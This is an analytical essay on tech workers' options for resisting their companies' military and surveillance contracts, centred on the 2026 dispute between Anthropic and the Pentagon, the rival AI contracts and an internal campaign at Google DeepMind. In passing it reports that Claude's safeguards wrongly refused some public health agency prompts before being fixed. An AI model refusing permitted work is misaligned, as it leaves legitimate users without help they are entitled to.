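# Can tech employees change their companies' surveillance and military work? Internal reform, refusal, collective action, regulation and market pressure

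## The work in dispute, who decides on it, and the dispute of 2026

Technology companies sell much of what they build to governments, including armies, police forces, border agencies and intelligence services. Some of the engineers and researchers who make these products object to particular uses, most often surveillance and killing. The best-known early protest came in 2018, when Google employees opposed Project Maven, a US military programme that analysed drone footage with AI. In 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) had a larger dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over whether a supplier may set its own limits on how the military uses its product.

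### What the companies sell

The simplest product is cloud hosting, in which a company rents out storage and computing power, as Google and Amazon have done for the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. Face recognition software matches a face in a picture against a database, and Amazon sold its version to American police departments until 2020. The data company Palantir has long supplied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement with data analysis tools that join records from many sources so that officers can find people. The newest products are general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which any paying customer can use for reading, writing, programming and analysis.

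An engineer who designs a missile knows what it is for, but someone who makes a language model better at reading long documents improves it for hospitals, law firms and intelligence analysts at once, and cannot withhold the improvement from any one of them. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who feared that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

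The builders and their employer may never find out whether that has happened. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, the company cannot see what Pentagon users type into Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. An objection to this kind of work must therefore usually rest on what the product could do or on the terms of sale, rather than on a known act. The DeepMind researcher conceded that today's models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, and said the worry was about the precedent for later ones. A critic can fairly call that speculative, but the evidence that would settle the matter is on classified networks that most of the staff cannot access.

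### How a company makes a government contract

A government contract usually starts with a sales team that deals only with public-sector customers. Engineers then check whether the product meets the agency's needs and security rules, which can take a long time. The Pentagon, for example, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Lawyers negotiate the terms, including any list of forbidden uses. Some companies send sensitive deals to an internal ethics or safety review, which normally only advises. Top executives decide on large or contentious deals.

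In 2026 top executives handled the contentious part themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo on 26 February that he had held meetings on a possible Pentagon deal, would meet the safety teams the next day, and would arrange a meeting for all employees as soon as possible. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported the memo, and OpenAI announced its deal about a day later. Google told its staff less. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan complained that the company had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating a contract or had signed one.

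Employees can enter this process at several points. Engineers can raise problems while they assess whether the product is fit for use, policy staff can draft the forbidden uses, and safety researchers can report what the model does unreliably. Employees have the most room to change a deal early on, before anyone has promised the customer anything, but that is also when the fewest people know the deal exists. After the contract is signed, they can mostly just decline a task, protest or leave. Sometimes another company makes the sale. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products, so part of the decision lay with firms where Anthropic's employees had no say.

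Employees, and outsiders who agree with them, try to change the result in five ways. Internal reform means staying in the job and changing the work through persuasion, ethics review, contract terms or product design. Individual refusal means one employee declining a task or resigning on moral grounds. In collective action, employees press a demand together, by petition, walkout, strike or union. Regulation moves the decision from the company to the law, which can restrict what suppliers sell or what agencies buy and do. Market pressure comes from customers, investors and job candidates, who can take their money or labour elsewhere. Many people reject all five and hold that elected governments, not the staff of their suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself.

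In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining within it "voice". Internal reform is voice, resignation is exit, and a petition is voice that often carries an unspoken threat of exit. Hirschman's main point was that each affects the other. Managers listen more closely to people who could leave, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most leave first and their complaints stop.

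### Contract, policy and technology

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, adopt it as company policy, or build it into the technology. Each kind of limit is enforced differently.

If a customer breaks contractual limits on use, the supplier can sue or stop supplying, but it first has to find out about the breach. The District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did.

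Company policy binds nobody but the company, which can change its mind. After Project Maven, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it took the pledge off its public website. (A usage policy that the customer has accepted as a term of sale is a contractual limit, whatever its title.)

Technical safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that screen what goes in and out), and keeping the model on the supplier's own servers so that nobody can load it onto a weapon. These safeguards do not depend on a court or the customer's goodwill, but they can misfire. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix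 the problem. Safeguards also last only while the supplier runs the system and keeps the contractual right to leave them on. Anthropic had given up most of this control on Claude Gov. The only monitoring tool recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read, and it could not intervene.

### From "any lawful use" to the supply chain label

The Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until the autumn of 2025. In July it had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Then the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses".

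An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. The blogger Zvi called this language highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Legal experts told Nolan that the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act would seem to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, but that the government may buy commercially available data from brokers and use AI to assemble a detailed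 picture of a person's life. If they are right, a promise to stay within the law does not rule out the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Defence officials told Axios that they objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, and that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of swiftly deploying autonomous weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the supplier of a critical system creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument has force, because a commander cannot plan around a tool if its maker may dispute what the contract permits during an operation.

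But the evidence that Anthropic would behave that way was thin. Michael cited a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to telephone for permission to depart from a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, based on press reports in the court record. Michael did not point to any step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

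On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He threatened otherwise to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply what national security requires. A judge later pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter in support.

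The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." No other American company has received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case summary current to autumn 2026.

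### What the other companies signed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the clause before the rupture. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of it. Google's became public in late April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Nolan, writing three days later, counted Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among those that had accepted similar terms. Much less is public about the xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon contracts than about the other two.

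OpenAI claimed the same red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Yet, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it accepted the clause letting the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. A further sentence restricts the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently. The other protections are technical. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safeguards, and it can update its classifiers to check that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. In a memo to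 Anthropic's staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

Anthropic and OpenAI each made a valid criticism of the other. Anthropic's limits were clear, but it could not have detected a breach. OpenAI might detect one, but most of its contract is not public, so it is uncertain what it could do if the use was lawful. After customers boycotted OpenAI and its staff protested, Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

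The lawyers and researchers whom Nolan consulted thought Google's terms were even weaker than OpenAI's. The agreement says the technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee, and that it "should not be used for" either. Experts said that wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's gave none. Bullock also read the agreement as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use, which nothing OpenAI has published requires it to do. That requirement probably matters more than the wording of the red lines, because technical safeguards are the one kind of limit that works without the customer's consent.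 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called the Google agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI has released a smaller portion of its contract, as Bullock noted, and other clauses could undercut the guarantee.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in the federal district court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. It has won the first case and, so far, lost the second.

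The California case concerned a military procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin of the District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In the August ruling, she noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, and that the government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

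The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition that also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case ran because they did not want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only skilfully operate or control, with no bad motive required, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had it. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon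 cannot keep using old versions for ever. They accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech, but found that its refusal of a contract term had caused the exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law targets deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under the majority's reading, technical safeguards seem no safer for a supplier than contractual ones, since a classifier that blocks a lawful request literally denies a function.

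Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has put the government's appeal against Lin's provisional order on hold until the D.C. Circuit case is resolved. In July, a draft defence bill in Congress contained language to stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

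For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. It has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and in March it ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. It cannot enforce the wider ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and Lin's judgment also bars the government from carrying out the president's order to the other agencies. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, still began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April.

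## The case for changing the work from inside

The argument for internal reform rests on four claims about employees who stay. They know what the company is building, so they can object to the right thing. They can change a design or contract while it is still a draft. Managers listen to them because they are loyal and understand the technology. And if they left, the company would hire people who care less. Supporters conclude that a worried engineer does more good by staying. That conclusion also depends on an assumption they rarely state, that the harm the engineer prevents outweighs the harm the engineer's ordinary work adds in the meantime.

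### Microsoft, DeepMind and Palantir

In October 2018, some Microsoft employees wanted the company to withdraw its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract (The Register, 2018). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied in a blog post that it would not. He argued that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that withdrawing would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about using new technologies responsibly (Axios, *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military*, 2018). Smith also told an interviewer that Microsoft would be "more persuasive if we're engaged", and pointed out that it had sued the government several times over surveillance and immigration (Versano and Heath, 2018).

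Smith was defending a company's influence over a government. Microsoft could have that influence and still ignore its own engineers. He and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed the subject at a regular staff meeting, and Smith conceded that some people were still uneasy, according to the Associated Press (2018). He offered to let employees with ethical concerns work on other projects, as The Sociable's *Microsoft employees with ethical concerns of military tech use* (2018) reported. The offer treats individuals decently, but it fits badly with the case for engagement because it removes the people most likely to notice a problem from the project where it would arise.

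Microsoft's later record is mixed. In 2026 it filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Google did not do, but by May Microsoft had accepted Pentagon terms similar to those Anthropic had refused.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, came to support working from inside after first seeking formal safeguards. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence use of its technology. Hassabis later tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes what Hassabis told his biographer about this period. He had first wanted to secure safety in a "trustless" way, through rules that hold whoever is in charge. He came to prefer "real trust" and a seat at the table,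 "so when a safety issue comes up" he could help decide it. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, a reasonable worry that applies equally to executives, who have salaries, shares and friendships at stake.

Nabeel Qureshi, who spent eight years at Palantir, makes the fullest version of this case in *Reflections on Palantir* (2024). The essay divides the company's work into ordinary corporate jobs, plainly good causes such as pandemic response, and grey areas such as immigration enforcement, policing, spying and war. Qureshi argues that institutions in the grey areas have to exist, and that refusing to deal with any of them is "an abdication of responsibility". Someone who works with them is betting that they do more good than harm and that "being in the room is better than not". As an example of Palantir being selective about its customers, Qureshi says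 that during the first Trump administration it stopped working with the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement but continued with the investigative branch. Qureshi also says Palantir's software helped stop several terror attacks, without giving details.

Qureshi still owned Palantir shares when writing the essay, and had mostly worked on health care and biology. But Qureshi acknowledges that the reasoning can become "a fully general argument for doing whatever the power structure wants". The only safeguard Qureshi offers is to judge case by case, which means asking what the people involved in a particular contract changed.

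### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

One such contract is the agreement Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the preceding months trying to prevent or improve it, but failed. In July he published a long account of this, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. The other people in it might describe the events differently, but The New York Times reported two important parts at the time, a staff petition and the Pentagon's doubts about Google.

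In January, Department of Homeland Security officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and he first campaigned to end those sales. When the Pentagon began to press AI companies for "all lawful use" terms, he widened the campaign to keep Google from accepting them.

Turner decided against a mass protest. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he assumed that its executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes. He guessed that they would not much mind losing a hundred ordinary research engineers, but that losing ten people who were very hard to replace would hurt the business. Even ten might be too many, because if several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer each of them a huge bonus to stay. Once a few accepted, the others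 would doubt that leaving could change anything.

So Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had publicly condemned the killing of Pretti, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge already committed Dean to leaving if Google sold the Pentagon its AI without restrictions. Turner wrote to him in February, and Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Dean then agreed to have lunch with Turner.

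The Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic before the lunch took place. On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organising in large channels, so he contacted these people privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition to Dean. Turner still used numbers, but to show one powerful executive that he would have employees' support.

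On 9 March Anthropic sued, and AI professionals from competing companies filed a court brief that called its concerns legitimate. Turner recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind. He also approached Dean, who signed even though Google had stayed silent in public. Nine days later the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests, and the brief had reinforced that memory. According to a former official, some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

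Turner reasonably takes some credit for this hesitation, but Google signed about six weeks later. The hesitation is also weak evidence about quiet persuasion, because the officials were worried about a public signature and an old mass protest.

Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review government contracts. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Throughout that month, senior managers assured Turner that the leadership shared his concerns and would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. He sent them a memo predicting that Google would, citing its many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust action. He was right. The senior managers had misjudged the most important AI contract Google was negotiating, which counts against the claim that insiders know what their company is doing.

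### How the review body would have worked

Turner had drafted his 25-page proposal in his own time, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. He later published a version that any supplier could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). The framework has two rules and a procedure for applying them.

The first rule, on weapons, requires a person to form an independent judgment about each use of force. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to weigh them breaks the rule, even if somebody nominally approves each one. Defences that shoot down incoming missiles are exempt. The other rule forbids using the AI to profile individuals from bulk data unless investigators already have facts about the particular person. It covers data bought from brokers, where a gap in American law had worried Anthropic. Profiling people in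 the United States also requires a judge's approval.

The procedure is easiest to follow through an invented case. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to pick out possible targets in drone footage. Because the contract involves targeting, the review body must see it before anyone signs. The body has seven members, appointed by the chief scientist. At least four come from AI research, two from the teams that serve government customers, and one from outside the field, such as a lawyer who knows the law of war. They have ten working days, which they can extend by ten more. (Contracts for translation or logistics go ahead at once, and the body checks them afterwards.)

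If the members find that the contract breaks a rule, they tell the chief scientist within two working days. The chief scientist then has two working days to overrule them or pass the matter to the chief executive, who may also overrule them. Whoever overrules them must explain the decision in writing. If a majority of the members still disagree, the case counts toward the number of overrides in a yearly report to all the company's AI employees. Five of the seven members can also send a finding about weapons to a board committee, and six can send one about profiling.

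The body therefore cannot block a contract, and its only real veto is over the removal of monitoring tools. For any contract that touches either rule, the model must run where the company can watch for misuse and suspend service within 72 hours. On military networks cut off from the company, the customer could use only narrow models for jobs such as speech recognition, with other abilities removed as far as researchers can manage.

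This looks weak, and Turner designed it that way to give executives less reason to refuse. The body's limited power comes from informing other employees. An engineer assigned to a project could ask whether it complied with the rules and, if leadership had overridden a finding, decline to work on it without penalty. To dissolve the body, the company would have to give all AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. In Hirschman's terms, the design ties voice to exit, because executives who ignore the reviewers cannot easily hide that from employees who might leave.

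Still, the design has weaknesses. The yearly report would give counts but no reasons, because the findings would be legally privileged and the company would hold the privilege. The chief scientist could remove members by giving a written explanation. Turner made the whole structure depend on that office because he was relying on Dean, who left Google in August to co-found a research company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports Dean's and Hassabis's moves but does not link either to the Pentagon deal. A succession clause would have passed Dean's powers to the body's chair, but a body founded in the spring would have needed that clause within months.

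The Pentagon was a larger obstacle. The framework would let Google accept an "all lawful use" clause only if its reviewers could read the government's legal reasoning, and Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused. He argues that Google could then have turned down the deal, or might have taken a joint position with OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic makes the plan even riskier, because a supplier that can suspend service can also "deny" a function.

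Google never reached these questions. On 1 April, after other routes had failed, Turner messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. At first neither replied, then one referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would hear nothing for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July to accept the new terms, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him an assessment. In late April he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed.

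Turner had much of what an employee is supposed to need to change a company from inside. He was an expert, he raised his concerns politely and early, and he offered a worked-out alternative. The head of his division read at least enough of his message to pass it on, but Turner could not get a decision. The proposal may have had faults that the policy staff never explained to him, and 25 pages of new governance is a lot to adopt during a negotiation. But a company that wanted its employees' expertise would at least have told him its objections.

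### The drone contest that Google left

Google made the opposite decision about another project in early 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. According to The Next Web, the software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's entry was among the successful ones, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review.

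Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said that it wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective", as quoted in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Both explanations could be true. The review came before the withdrawal but may not have caused it, and the records are not public. Still, this is the best recent evidence for internal reform at Google, because it suggests that reviewers can end a weapons project when executives let them, even after the company has submitted a winning bid. Turner welcomed it as a sign that Google's review sometimes has real power.

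The drone software's reviewers, though, had the advantage of knowing what it was for. The April agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", as reported by Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and the Pentagon decides on the purposes later. A future request to steer a drone need never come before Google's reviewers. An ethics process designed to judge projects one at a time can do little once the company has sold permission for all of them together.

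The contest continued after Google's exit, since OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also advanced. An internal success of this kind keeps one company's engineers out of a project, but whether the weapon is built depends on the other companies.

### Why managers can discount a dissenter who stays

The Vietnam War provides an old counterexample to the claim that managers listen to loyal experts. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who served in the State Department and the White House in the 1960s, wrote in 1968 about officials who had doubted the war from inside the government. Their colleagues made their dissent part of the routine instead of silencing it. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate, and the others asked for his objections from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel that they had heard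 the other side, while the escalation went on. Thomson also repeated a story that President Johnson used to greet one doubting aide, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When everyone knows what a dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance, and they lose nothing by doing so if the dissenter is plainly never going to resign. Hirschman noticed that the urge to stay may be strongest when a policy is at its worst, because even slight influence over something so dangerous seems too valuable to give up.

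Technology companies offer good conditions for trying to change the work from inside. Qureshi admired Palantir's tolerance of criticism and recalls an email thread in which a junior engineer argued fiercely with a director, with about a thousand colleagues copied in. Such openness is healthier than enforced silence, but a firm can be sincerely proud of it and still sign the same contracts. Qureshi does not say that the argument changed anything, or that employees brought about the company's break with the deportation branch.

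Turner's strategy was partly an attempt to escape this trap, because a threat to leave from Dean would have hurt Google badly, while 125 hearts in a chat channel did it no harm. Turner believes that Dean never made such a threat. Dean's signature on the Anthropic brief seems to have worried the Pentagon more than it worried Google. Pentagon officials treated it as a warning that Google might withdraw, but Google's executives knew Dean and could see that he was still at work.

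Research on ethical concerns inside companies supports the same conclusion, though it mostly deals with other products. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about concerns they had identified themselves. These ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether an entire industry should exist, and included military work and surveillance. The engineers often failed to resolve them. Some could not risk losing their jobs, and others were held back by their organisations' incentives. Even relatively powerful engineers frequently lacked the power to act, and the study concludes that teaching people to spot ethical problems does little unless they can also act on them. Such a study attracts people who have concerns to report, so it cannot show how often raising them succeeds, but it does weaken the idea that companies go wrong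 mainly because nobody has told them about a problem.

People whose job is ethics fare little better, judging by Sanna Ali and colleagues' *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Their companies had adopted principles but not put them into practice. Teams organised their work around product launches, which ethical review threatened to delay. Managers set numerical goals, and ethical harm is difficult to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the ethics workers depended on. Anyone who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised groups. Turner had a similar scheduling problem, because the policy team needed months to do its work and the negotiation had only weeks left.

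Newer evidence is scarce. Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, proposes a storytelling tool to help technology workers think about the geopolitical effects of their work. Reis presents no data but assumes that organisational pressure can make these effects socially risky to discuss.

All this suggests that an employee's position in the company matters more than their persuasiveness. In the clearest internal success of 2026, at Anthropic, the person who objected to the Pentagon's terms was the chief executive. Turner cites Anthropic as proof that ethical commitments can survive pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that an engineer several levels below the chief executive can make a company keep its commitments.

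### Hidden successes and political capital

Defenders of staying fairly reply that outsiders mostly see the failures. When an engineer talks a manager out of a bad feature, nobody announces it. A company that gives up a contract on ethical grounds may prefer to give the customer a blander reason. For example, Google cited resourcing when it left the drone contest in February, and the public heard about the ethics review only in late April. There may be other cases that no reporter has found.

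Turner answers that real influence should show in the results. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but considers Google's terms close to the worst he could have imagined. If the seat at the table were worth what Hassabis claims, "you'd expect more to show for it". Turner similarly argues that if Dean had threatened to leave, the contract would probably contain at least one binding limit.

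The inference about Dean is weaker than Turner suggests. Turner thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his framework. If it would have rejected every binding limit, a threat from Dean would either have made Google walk away or failed, and a failed threat would not have changed the wording. But the Pentagon did let OpenAI run its own safeguards. Google had more money and several famous signatories of the 2018 pledge in senior posts, yet it appears to have settled for less than OpenAI got. It is hard to see what the signatories achieved by being there, unless they kept Google from accepting worse terms.

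The other reply is that influence runs out if people use it on every grievance, so a sensible insider gives way on some matters to win a more important one later. Thomson had watched officials reason like this about Vietnam and called it the "effectiveness trap". They kept saving their influence for a later, more important issue, and keeping quiet became a habit that continued when those issues came.

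Turner argues that saving capital might explain why someone avoids a public statement, but not why they refuse private help that would use up almost none. He had asked for such help outside Google too, from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its founder, Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, had agreed on stage to seek a statement from the group. No statement followed, and a request for private introductions to decision-makers at Google went unanswered. Turner also doubts that a better occasion to use the capital will come, since he can hardly imagine a clearer red line for Gemini than this deal. And he thinks that unused capital shrinks. When people who have pledged never to support autonomous weapons stay on after a deal like Google's, he writes, their next commitment "is worth less", because those who negotiate with them have learned that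 they can safely ignore the pledge.

An executive might still have judged that this was a bad fight to pick. The Pentagon was demanding the same clause from every supplier, it had just shown with Anthropic what could happen to a company that refused, and Google had antitrust cases to worry about. Outsiders can't tell such a judgment from a loss of nerve, and the executive may not be able to either. The best protection against that confusion is to decide beforehand what would be too much, and to tell someone. The signatories of the 2018 pledge did this in public, which is why Turner thinks they owe an explanation if they stay. Qureshi, too, allows that a person in the room may "later have to leave and sound the alarm". Turner left on 9 June with no other job. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori,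 resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

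## The case for refusing or resigning, and what one refusal changes

People who quit over a contract usually do so because they do not want to take part in something wrong and because they hope that leaving will help prevent it. If the company hires a replacement the next morning, the resignation does little to prevent the work, but the person who left is still not taking part in it. Critics who call a resignation pointless overlook that first reason. Defenders are also wrong when they assume that a conscientious resignation must have been effective.

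### George and the weapons laboratory

*Against Utilitarianism*, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, first published in 1973, gives the best-known example. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support the family, which is hurting all of them. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare and wants to refuse. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job would go to a contemporary of his who has no scruples and would push the research harder.

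Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall results, will tell George to accept because his family gains and the research slows down. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's, which he tied to integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. Because of what a stranger would otherwise do, George would have to spend his career on something he opposes.

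A utilitarian may answer that George is being squeamish, and that other people will suffer so that he can avoid taking part. Williams replied that calling George squeamish adds no new consideration. The utilitarian is only asking him to look at his own feelings from the utilitarian point of view, which is the view in dispute. The reply is fair, but it does not prove that George should refuse. Williams himself allowed that consequences could outweigh a person's objections. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams mainly complained that utilitarians find the answer obvious. An engineer who could prevent a massacre by staying would have a serious reason to stay.

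George's case also conveniently assumes that he would do the job less well than his rival, since only then would he slow the research. If he works as hard as his employer expects, most of the benefit disappears, but working slowly on purpose means deceiving his colleagues every day for years. An engineer who takes a surveillance job to keep a zealot out of it faces the same choice.

### How far complicity reaches

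George would be doing the weapons research himself. Most employees of a large technology company are much further from the contracts they dislike, and some work on unrelated products. Whether these employees take part in the wrong at all depends on what counts as complicity.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intended to do his part in what they did together. On this view, the fact that a project would have gone ahead anyway does not excuse an engineer who worked on it.

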